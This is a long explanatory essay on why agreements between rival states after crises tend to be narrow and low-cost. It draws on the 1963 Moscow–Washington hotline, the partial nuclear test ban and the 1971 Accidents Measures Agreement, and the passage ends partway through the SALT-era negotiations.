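# Why crisis-born agreements between rivals tend to be narrow and low-cost

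## What crisis-born agreements are and how to measure their narrowness

A crisis-born agreement is an agreement between rival states that a particular shock or near-disaster prompted or sped up. The best-known case is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to open, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A recent candidate is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Such agreements often set up a line for urgent messages, require notice of a dangerous event, or set rules for how ships or aircraft behave when they meet, but they usually leave in place the weapons that caused the alarm.

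In September 2015 Russia began bombing in Syria, where American aircraft were already flying missions, and within weeks the two militaries signed a narrow memorandum on flight safety. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, a catalog of such pacts, air crews had to keep a safe distance, and the militaries set up a working group to deal with problems and a ground link in case communication in the air failed. Neither side agreed to fly fewer missions or change its targets.

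Judging how narrow that memorandum is compared with other agreements requires some definitions. An agreement is narrow if it covers few activities and leaves the main object of competition untouched. It is low-cost if neither side has to spend much money, disclose much information or give up any capability. A state's core advantage is the capability it relies on to stay ahead of its rival, such as its missile forces or its most advanced chips.

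### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Specialists usually divide agreements between rivals into two types, arms control and confidence-building measures. *Introduction and basic concepts*, from EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, defines arms control as regulating some aspect of military potential, usually with restraints and verification (checks that the other side is keeping its promise). Confidence-building measures improve communication or predictability without changing military capabilities. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the new AI channel as a confidence-building measure because it does not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance of AI power, and it has no enforcement or verification.

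The model for such measures is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states, the United States and Canada promised, among other things, to give 21 days' notice of military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. Darilek (1998) explains in *East–West Confidence-Building* that these promises aimed at openness. They did not limit anyone's forces or give anyone the right to check compliance. The duty to announce maneuvers also did not prevent them. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large ones near Poland's borders to intimidate Polish reformers.

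The line between confidence-building measures and arms control is blurry. In Stockholm in 1986, the same group of states lengthened the notice period to 42 days and accepted up to three inspections a year on any one country's territory, which the host could not refuse. By 1989 NATO was proposing to limit exercises of more than 40,000 troops to one every two years. The UN disarmament office's *Military CBMs* describes confidence-building measures as voluntary and usually modest in cost, but its list includes restrictions on the number and type of weapons in use, which most people would call arms control.

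Legal form is no better a guide to how much an agreement requires. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) treats an agreement's legal force, demands and monitoring as separate features that states combine in different ways. One of Raustiala's cases is the 2002 treaty on strategic offensive reductions between the United States and Russia. The treaty was legally binding, but according to a White House fact sheet, it codified cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced.

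### Depth, and why good compliance can mislead

These labels don't measure depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the standard account of it in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Ideally, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures in its policy area. Since nobody can observe perfect cooperation, they instead use how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The baseline can be the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the trend up to that day.

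An agreement's measured depth depends on the baseline. Suppose two rivals each own 1,000 long-range missiles and plan to have 1,400 in five years. A treaty capping each side at 1,400 requires no change from either, and both will comply fully. A cap of 1,000 has no depth measured against the forces held at signing, but it removes 400 planned missiles, or 29 percent of each side's planned force. A cap of 800 cuts each side's current force by 20 percent and its planned force by 43 percent.

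Downs and colleagues developed the idea in reply to what they called the managerial school, a group of lawyers and political scientists that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The managerial school had found that states mostly keep their treaties, that enforcement has little to do with it, and that most lapses come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. It inferred that better dispute procedures, technical help and transparency would improve cooperation more than punishment would. Downs and colleagues accepted most of the finding but disputed the inference, using a story about school orchestras to show why.

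A high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little beyond what states would have done anyway. States choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break. Similarly, a school orchestra that loses rehearsal time picks easier music, so it may make as few mistakes in concert as one that kept its rehearsals. Counting mistakes would therefore not show whether the cuts had done harm.

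Behind the story is a model of two states that would each gain from cheating on a deal to lower tariffs, but would both lose if the deal collapsed. A state that cheats pockets a one-time gain, c. The other side then suspends the treaty for T periods, and the cheater loses the treaty's benefit, b, in each of them. If states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

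c ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Deeper treaties raise both b and c, but in the model c rises faster, so the punishment has to grow. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and started from tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5 percent needed a threat of suspension for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension could not sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose for the example, which they meant to illustrate the general relation between depth and punishment. A hotline needs no punishment because neither side gains by cutting the line, so c is close to zero.

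The record of nuclear arms control gives them a good deal of support. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had already started. SALT II, in 1979, required real cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The most ambitious arms agreement they discuss, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, also had the most trouble with compliance. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced.

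The treaties from the end of the Cold War are difficult cases for Downs and colleagues. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 (START) cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the baseline describes the behavior of a Soviet system that no longer exists. This is not very convincing for the INF treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved, and anyone free to revise the baseline afterwards can make almost any agreement look shallow. They acknowledge that the measure is crude. It also does not capture an agreement's value, since a shallow agreement can still do a lot of good if it prevents one mistaken launch.

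The orchestra problem applies to survival as well as compliance. Russia Matters recorded the 1963 hotline and the agreements on nuclear accidents (1971) and incidents at sea (1972) as still in force in January 2020, whereas Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007. New START, the last treaty capping the deployed strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, lapsed in 2026. CISS, a Pakistani research center, notes that this left the two countries without binding limits. Governments have little reason to leave an agreement that requires them to give up almost nothing, so this record doesn't show that hotlines are the better design.

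### Five questions for any agreement

Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it, and for many agreements nobody can do that with much confidence. Five questions help measure depth using evidence that is easier to find.

1. What does the agreement cover?
2. Does it limit a core advantage?
3. What does it force a state to reveal?
4. Who judges compliance?
5. What does it cost to leave?

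The question about core advantages should be answered separately for each party. Raustiala suspects that powerful states shape commitments to suit themselves, so an agreement of moderate average depth may require a lot from the weaker side and almost nothing from the stronger.

Disclosure has a downside even for a state that intends to keep its word. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a monitor who checks whether a declared AI training run stayed under an agreed limit. The same data could show how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and which facilities do national-security work. Daley calls a duty to warn the weaker but still useful bargain because it requires much less than a limit on capability.

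Many agreements don't name a third party to judge compliance. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that about half of a random sample of United Nations-registered agreements had provisions for settling disputes. Lacking such provisions is therefore common, and not particular to agreements signed in a hurry. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization*, list obligation, precision and delegation as the three components of a legalized agreement, where delegation means having a third party make such decisions.

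The drawbacks of leaving an agreement include both the notice period in the text and whatever the rival does next. The rival's response is the punishment in the tariff model.

We can apply these questions to two invented agreements. One is a text link between two capitals. The other is the cap of 800 missiles from the example above, with short-notice inspections and a joint commission for complaints.

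| Question | Hotline | Cap of 800 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Messages between two offices | Every long-range missile on both sides |
| Does it limit a core advantage? | No | Yes: each side scraps 200 missiles and drops its plan for 400 more |
| What does it force a state to reveal? | The technical details of one terminal | The number and location of its missiles, and whatever else inspectors notice at the bases |
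| Who judges compliance? | Hardly anyone needs to, since both sides notice a dead line | Inspectors report and the commission hears complaints, but each government draws its own conclusion |
| What does it cost to leave? | A useful line and some goodwill | A rival free to build to 1,400 or beyond, and the expense of building to match |

The hotline is narrow and low-cost on every row, but real agreements are often mixed. If the missile treaty set its cap at 1,400, the answers on coverage, disclosure and judging would not change. Each side would still have to let inspectors onto its bases, but they would only confirm that it was building what it had planned to build anyway. The treaty would be broad and intrusive but have no depth. Other agreements are narrow but deep. A rule against simulated attacks on a rival's ships is narrow because it leaves both fleets as they are, but it can change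 what captains do every week.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that crises produce narrow agreements may mean one of three things. The frequency claim is that agreements signed after crises are usually narrow. The comparison claim is that they are narrower than the agreements rivals reach in calm times. The causal claim is that the crisis itself makes them narrow. Each claim could be true even if the next one is false.

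To test the frequency claim, a researcher needs a list of crises, drawn up before looking at what followed them, and every agreement the two rivals signed within a fixed period after each crisis. Starting from a list of famous agreements would bias the test, because people remember the ones that fit the story. The length of the period matters a great deal, because a short window will include mostly hotlines, which two governments can agree on in months, and miss missile treaties, which take years. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* credits the Cuban missile crisis with setting off a decade of crisis-management measures and arms control. With a ten-year window, the SALT agreements could therefore count partly as results of the same crisis that led to the hotline.

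Testing the comparison claim requires a second list, of agreements rivals signed when there had been no recent crisis. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, has assembled a dataset of all the arms control agreements that states have proposed since 1945, with their dates of signature and entry into force. Somebody could start there, but would still have to match those dates to crises and answer the five questions for each agreement. The gap may be smaller than the familiar story implies. The table of American agreements since 1945 that Downs and colleagues compiled includes one from 1992 on armored blankets and another on conversion kits for railcars, and no near-disaster prompted either. If most treaties ask for little, narrow agreements after crises may simply be typical treaties. CISS raises the possibility that the comparison claim is backwards, and that significant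 arms control comes only when the world has been close to nuclear disaster.

The causal claim is the hardest to test, because the evidence has to show what the same leaders would have signed without the scare. The best evidence is archival, such as drafts from before and after the event and records of why officials dropped the more demanding ones. In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) used archives to study a related question, whether nuclear crises lead to arms control at all. Bidgood finds that some did not, and that where arms control did follow, leaders' earlier beliefs explain it better than any lesson from the crisis. Kennedy had favored arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis gave him an opening to pursue it. A president who put more faith in deterrence might have responded to the same scare with a buildup. Bidgood does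 not measure how deep the resulting agreements were, but the findings suggest looking at who was in office before crediting or blaming the crisis.

Domestic upheaval is another rival explanation. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that leadership changes and public unrest make arms control between adversaries more likely because they make a change in foreign policy possible. A new leader can easily take office in the same year as an international crisis, and if researchers record only the crisis, their estimate of its effect will include the effect of the new leader.

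Even if agreements signed in crisis years are clearly shallower than those signed in calm years, this would not prove that crises make agreements shallower. Suppose two rivals would have signed nothing in a given year, but a near-collision leads them to open a hotline. This shallow agreement lowers the average depth of post-crisis agreements, even though the crisis slightly increased cooperation between the two governments. Showing that a crisis narrowed an agreement would require evidence of a deeper draft that both governments were prepared to sign but put aside because of the crisis.

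## 1958–1963: The Moscow–Washington hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The crisis ended on October 28, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey. Within ten months the two governments had signed the hotline agreement and, together with Britain, a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both ideas had appeared in draft treaties before the crisis.

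### A line that both sides had already proposed

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) dates the first, unsuccessful proposal for a direct line to 1958 at the latest. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, published an open letter asking President Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a telephone line with interpreters standing by around the clock. In the campaign that followed, according to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher 1990), thousands of readers wrote letters, and Gorkin got Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev to support the idea in public. Inside the government, Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy for the Defense Department, took a similar proposal to Henry Owen, a State Department planner, who won over Gerard Smith, the head of the department's policy planning staff.

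Other officials resisted the hotline. Some at the State Department feared the president would deal with the Soviet leader behind their backs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. A bigger obstacle was that the hotline had become part of a much larger negotiation.

In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty submitted to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. In July, three months before the crisis, the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft. But according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), the Soviet Union would not separate such measures from its program for general and complete disarmament. The United States would have had to accept the rest of that program to get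 a teleprinter link.

On December 12, 1962, six weeks after the crisis, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of accidental war. It listed several measures, including the direct line, and suggested that governments could adopt them together or separately. On April 5, 1963, the Soviet Union accepted the direct line without the other measures. Miller writes that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed the decision to the crisis. Detailed talks took 19 sessions, by Thacher's count, and ended with the signing of the agreement on June 20.

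In one sense the crisis made the agreement narrow, because it separated the hotline from a disarmament package. But neither government was close to signing the other's version of that package, so the realistic alternative to a hotline in 1963 was no agreement.

### Message delays in October 1962

The longest delay historians usually cite is that of Khrushchev's private letter of October 26, which offered a way out of the crisis. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington, and the embassy translated it and sent it in four parts. Chang and Kornbluh's hour-by-hour chronology (1998) records that the first part reached the State Department at 6:00 p.m. and the last at 9:00 p.m. The State Department's copy, reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), shows that the White House had it at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after delivery. When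 the Soviets accepted the hotline in 1963, Time magazine reported that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, an underestimate.

The leaders found faster ways to communicate, but they were less private. On October 27 Radio Moscow began broadcasting Khrushchev's next message at 9:00 a.m. Washington time, and a White House news ticker had the full text by 11:03. That evening Kennedy gave his reply to the press as well as to the embassy. He answered Khrushchev's final message on October 28 before the official text had arrived, as he mentioned in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Broadcasting made bargaining harder because everyone could hear what each leader demanded and conceded.

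Slow official channels also gave weight to unofficial ones. At lunch on October 26, Aleksandr Fomin, the chief Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, suggested a settlement to ABC News reporter John Scali. American officials assumed that the Kremlin had sent him, and they read Khrushchev's letter that night with Fomin's terms in mind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Fomin was acting on his own initiative.

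A direct line would have fixed only some of what went wrong. Khrushchev's message of October 27 contradicted the previous day's letter because he had added a demand, the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and a faster machine would only have delivered the contradiction sooner. A hotline would have been more useful when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska that same day through a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Air Force records suggest that the American fighters sent to help it carried nuclear missiles. Kennedy had no quick, private way to tell Khrushchev that the flight was a mistake.

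### Teleprinters, tapes and test messages

The memorandum is only four sentences long. Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum reserved the line for emergencies but did not define an emergency, and neither side had to send a message during one.

A technical annex covered the equipment:

- A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and served as the backup.
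- Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters, with spare parts for a year. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated.
- The Soviet Union bought four encoding machines for its end from the United States.
- The Soviet Union paid for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the part between Washington and London, and they split the cost of the stretch in between.

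The encoding machines combined each character with a random one from a punched tape, and the receiving machine needed an identical tape to decode the message. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. Because secrecy depended on the tapes, neither side had to show the other how its more sensitive codes worked.

Gorkin wanted a telephone. Kennedy preferred text because he thought a few heated words on the phone could lead to war. *Hot Line* (Associated Press, 1985) adds that live translation risked errors and that written messages gave leaders time to consult. The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's nearly 3,000-word letter of October 26 would have taken about 45 minutes to send.

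The hotline opened on August 30, 1963. To check it, the Pentagon sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets sent one every odd hour. Operators avoided anything political. The Americans sent the rules of golf and praise of chili, and the Soviets replied with passages on ancient machines for lifting water and on 17th-century Russian hairstyles.

The tests mattered because the cable was vulnerable. Thacher collected press reports that a Danish bulldozer operator, a Finnish farmer and a manhole fire in Maryland had each cut it. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite links, one using Soviet satellites and the other the commercial Intelsat system. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* kept the old circuits running until the satellite links worked and both sides agreed to retire the old circuits. The satellite links did not enter service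 until January 1978, a long delay for emergency equipment, and the cable stayed on as a backup.

Even this agreement had domestic critics. In their 1964 platform, Republicans complained that Kennedy's administration had opened a hotline with a sworn enemy before a proven friend. Allies also wanted a hotline. Britain tried to join the original deal, according to Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), which argues that governments came to value hotlines more for prestige than for use in crises.

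### The first serious use, in June 1967

On June 5, 1967, Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. It was the hotline's first substantive message. Kosygin wanted an immediate ceasefire and urged President Johnson to use American influence on Israel. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on June 10.

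The hotline was most useful on June 8, 1967, when an unidentified force attacked the *Liberty*, an American communications ship in the eastern Mediterranean, where Soviet ships were watching the American fleet. Johnson sent carrier planes to investigate and used the line to tell Kosygin why they were flying. When Israel admitted about an hour later that it had attacked the ship by mistake, Johnson passed that on too. Without these messages, Soviet commanders could easily have mistaken the flights for the start of American intervention.

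Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to complain that Israel was still attacking Syria despite Johnson's assurances, and he warned of Soviet military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

Miller concludes that a hotline will carry whatever the leaders want to send, including ultimatums. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, are more critical and call it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, especially when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up. They found that the leaders did not take account of an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it traveled more slowly than the hotline messages. They also note that nobody used the line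 in the tense weeks before the war. This evidence supports a modest claim, that the hotline helped Johnson explain a sudden military movement but did little to settle the dispute behind the crisis.

### How a full test ban became a partial one

On the day the hotline agreement was signed, the White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader agreements. A ban on all nuclear tests was the obvious candidate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating one since October 1958, and for almost three years none of them tested. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

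Khrushchev was writing to Kennedy about ending nuclear tests a month before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but testing continued during the crisis. The *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists an October 18 test in which an American aircraft dropped a 1.59-megaton hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, two days after Kennedy first met his advisers about the missiles.

#### Earthquakes and explosions

Negotiations for a full ban stalled over underground tests. If no radioactive material escapes, the main evidence that reaches other countries is a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. In principle, seismologists can tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so instruments on every side should record a first movement away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some instruments record a push first and others a pull. But when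 an event is small or distant, this first movement is lost in the ground's background vibration. If only a few stations record it clearly, and all of them are where the first movement was a push, their records of an earthquake look like those of an explosion.

In August 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists meeting in Geneva agreed on a design for a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, with 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected it to identify most events as powerful as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They also expected between 20 and 100 such events a year to remain unexplained.

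That estimate soon looked optimistic. Underground tests in Nevada that October produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of about 300 by detonating it in a huge cavity. Nobody could rule out that figure during the negotiations, though a small-scale American test in 1966 found a factor closer to 70.

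#### Haggling over inspections

American negotiators wanted the right to settle doubtful cases by sending inspectors to the site, where they could look for disturbed ground and drill for radioactive rock. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as potential spies. The two sides came to argue about how many visits a year each would accept.

| Date | American offer, inspections per year | Soviet offer, inspections per year |
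|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of suspicious events | 3, withdrawn in November |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

A simplified example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained events in the Soviet Union in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked events at random and always recognized a test site. Seven inspections would give them a 42 percent chance of catching at least one test, and three would give them a 20 percent chance. Both chances are low, although good intelligence about where to look would raise them. A government that feared exposure might still find even a 20 percent chance of being caught too risky.

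The gap narrowed most just after the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev's message of October 27 included an offer to sign a test ban, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and in December he again accepted two or three inspections. He believed American negotiators had told his officials that this would be enough. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and he felt cheated when Washington asked for more. The two sides never settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would lead the teams. By the summer Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer.

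So the crisis at first brought a full ban closer. The two sides settled for a partial ban after that attempt failed over a dispute that predated the crisis. Kennedy's earlier commitment to arms control also mattered, which is consistent with Bidgood's work. In August 1962, his government and Britain's had proposed a draft treaty that left out underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it, but Khrushchev accepted the idea of a partial ban in July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks, borrowing heavily from the 1962 draft.

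#### Why the partial ban needed no inspectors

Tests in the other environments can be detected from a distance. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive particles that the wind carries across borders, where aircraft can collect them on filters. The United States detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Atmospheric explosions also produce a flash, a radio pulse and low-frequency sound waves. Underwater explosions make sounds that travel thousands of kilometers through the sea.

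The ban was hardest to verify in space, since a country might in theory test far from Earth. But a secret test there would have been expensive and difficult, and on October 17, 1963, a week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first pair of satellites designed to detect such tests.

### What changed after 1963

Both countries continued testing. The usual counts below exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan and the American tests conducted jointly with Britain.

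| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests through 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Tests in 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| Tests from 1964 to the last one | 683 (last in 1992) | 494 (last in 1990) |
| Yearly average, first test through 1962 | 17 | 16 |
| Yearly average, 1964 to the last test | 24 | 18 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more than twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before it, and at a higher yearly rate. Their combined total fell from 175 tests in 1962 to 54 in 1964, but 1962 is a poor baseline for judging the treaty because both countries were making up for the years without tests.

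The treaty did change where tests took place, especially for the Soviet Union. By the end of 1962, the United States had tested underground dozens of times and the Soviet Union only twice, so Soviet weapons designers had to move almost their entire program. The treaty also kept both sides from testing very large bombs, where the Soviet Union was ahead, and from studying how explosions at high altitude would affect missile defenses. Some American opponents of the treaty thought these limits would hurt the United States more.

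The five questions give these answers for the two agreements.

| Question | Hotline, 1963 | Partial test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Emergency messages between two leaders | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and underground ones that spread debris across a border |
| Does it limit a core advantage? | No | Slightly: warhead development continued underground, but the largest bombs and high-altitude effects were off limits |
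| What does it force a state to reveal? | How some teleprinters and a cipher machine work | Nothing that a rival could not detect from outside |
| Who judges compliance? | Each side, from the hourly test messages | Each government, using its own instruments |
| What does it cost to leave? | The line itself; the text has no exit clause | Three months' notice, a rival free to test in the air again, and public anger about fallout |

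The test ban was broader than the hotline and had some depth, particularly for the Soviet Union. It still required little disclosure, because it excluded underground tests, which would have needed inspections to verify.

### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

Some critics argue that the partial ban did harm by reducing the pressure for a ban on all tests. In the 1950s and early 1960s, scientists found radioactive strontium from fallout in milk and children's teeth, and tens of thousands of people joined protests against testing. Once the tests went underground, the fallout mostly stopped, and so did much of the protest. A treaty banning all tests was not ready for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

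The politics of ratification support this argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to back the partial ban if the United States kept up a vigorous program of underground tests, and Kennedy promised the Senate that it would. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 to 19. So the modest deal left underground testing alone and also gave the weapons laboratories a political commitment that they could cite for years.

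It is hard to show that a full test ban was achievable. Public pressure was at its height between 1958 and 1963, and the negotiations still failed over inspections. Protest could influence Kennedy but had little effect on Khrushchev, who was refusing inspectors. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he had no reason to think it would accept three inspections a year. A more convincing version of the objection is that the partial ban let both leaders avoid the political risk of compromising on inspections, when they were only four inspections a year apart in early 1963. But negotiators had been stuck on the same problem for years before Khrushchev accepted the partial ban, so it is doubtful that more time would have helped.

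Defenders of the treaty can point to a definite benefit to weigh against an uncertain delay. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had dropped by more than 90 percent by the end of the century. Not all of this drop can be credited to the treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union might have stopped testing in the air for other reasons, and France and China, which did not sign, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the two superpowers conducted nearly all atmospheric tests in 1962, and neither has conducted one since.

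Defenders have weaker evidence for their claim that the treaty also opened the way to later ones, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1974 limit on the size of underground tests. The 1963 treaty committed its parties to keep seeking an end to all tests, and the 1968 treaty repeated that aim, but that one agreement followed another doesn't show that the first made the second possible. In 1991 other parties to the 1963 treaty tried to amend it to ban underground tests too, but each of the three original parties had a veto, and the United States made clear that it would use its own.

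## 1966–1973: The Accidents Measures Agreement

The hotline let leaders in Washington and Moscow quickly explain a dangerous event, but it did not require them to. They accepted a limited duty to do so on September 30, 1971, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each government promised to warn the other about some nuclear accidents, false alarms and missile tests. People had worried about accidental nuclear war since the 1950s, and two crashes of American bombers in the 1960s showed how an accident might happen.

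### Palomares and Thule

For much of the 1960s the United States kept B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. On January 17, 1966, one of these bombers collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, a farming village on Spain's southeastern coast. Seven of the eleven airmen died. Three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. The fourth fell into the sea, and the Navy took 80 days to recover it.

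Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule, an American air base in northwestern Greenland. The crew bailed out, and one died. The plane hit the sea ice about 12 kilometers from the base, and the conventional explosive in all four of its nuclear bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

Thule was a worse place for a crash than Palomares because it had a large radar that scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The bomber circled nearby so that, if the base went silent, its crew could report whether the cause was an attack or broken equipment. If the plane had come down on the radar, American commanders would have lost the station and the crew meant to explain the loss at the same moment, as they might have at the start of a Soviet attack.

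The United States responded to the crashes mostly on its own. It cut back the flights after Palomares and stopped putting nuclear weapons on them the day after the Thule crash. These decisions changed American behavior more than anything in the 1971 agreement did, and they required no negotiation. The United States also gave up fairly little by making them, because missiles in silos and submarines had made airborne bombers less necessary.

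### What each side proposed and refused

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969. They aimed mainly to limit offensive missiles and the antiballistic missiles (ABMs) designed to shoot them down. Gerard Smith, who had come to support a hotline while at the State Department, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. According to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the delegations discussed accidental war alongside the main talks from the early sessions, and both sides were concerned enough about it to make an agreement look possible.

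A note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970) summarizes the Soviet ideas that Semenov set out in Vienna on April 30, 1970. The Soviet Union wanted measures, some of them joint, to guard against accidental and unauthorized launches, and it wanted to agree on what to do if one happened. It also wanted steps to make war less likely if a third country carried out a "provocative attack." Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where submarines carrying nuclear missiles could patrol.

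Patrol limits would have affected a core American advantage. The best American submarine missiles of the time had a range of about 4,600 kilometers, so the submarines had to stay fairly close to the Soviet Union. Soviet submarines had to come even closer to American shores because their missiles had a shorter range, but Moscow depended less on its submarines. The Soviet Union had proposed patrol limits in 1968, along with a ban on flying nuclear-armed bombers beyond national borders, but the 1971 agreement included neither.

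The United States was wary of joint arrangements. A document published by the National Security Archive records that in May 1970 the American delegation, on instruction, revised a draft statement to remove any suggestion that the two countries might set up joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorized launches. It also shows that American officials thought it highly desirable that neither side feel forced to rely on launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. False alarms are especially dangerous under this policy, so a rule against it could have done a lot to prevent accidental war. But such a rule would also have limited how each side planned to save its missiles from a first strike, and the agreement did not restrict those plans.

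#### Joint action against a third country

The Soviet idea about third countries went much further than exchanging warnings. In the summer of 1970, Semenov handed Smith a note about it at a concert. The *Memorandum of Conversation* by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, records that on July 9 he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed almost to propose an alliance of the two superpowers against countries that had committed provocative acts.

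The obvious candidate was China, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969. Nixon was looking for an opening to Beijing, so he had good reason to avoid such an alliance. He had made the connection to China himself in June, when Kissinger reported that the Soviet idea of a limited deal was to restrict ABMs to defense against attacks by third countries. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon underlined the passage and wrote "very significant! China" beside it.

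Kissinger told Dobrynin that the technical means of notification should not be difficult, but that the political side of the Soviet proposal would change international relations as they had developed since the war. Dobrynin replied that he'd had doubts about the note himself and that Moscow would drop the offending clause if Washington wanted an agreement without it. He still described an agreement on provocative attack as the main political point for the Soviet Union.

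They found it harder to agree on what the accident measures should be tied to. Dobrynin asked why the two countries could not settle for a partial accord. Kissinger was willing in principle to discuss accidental war, but insisted that any limits on ABMs come with limits on offensive weapons.

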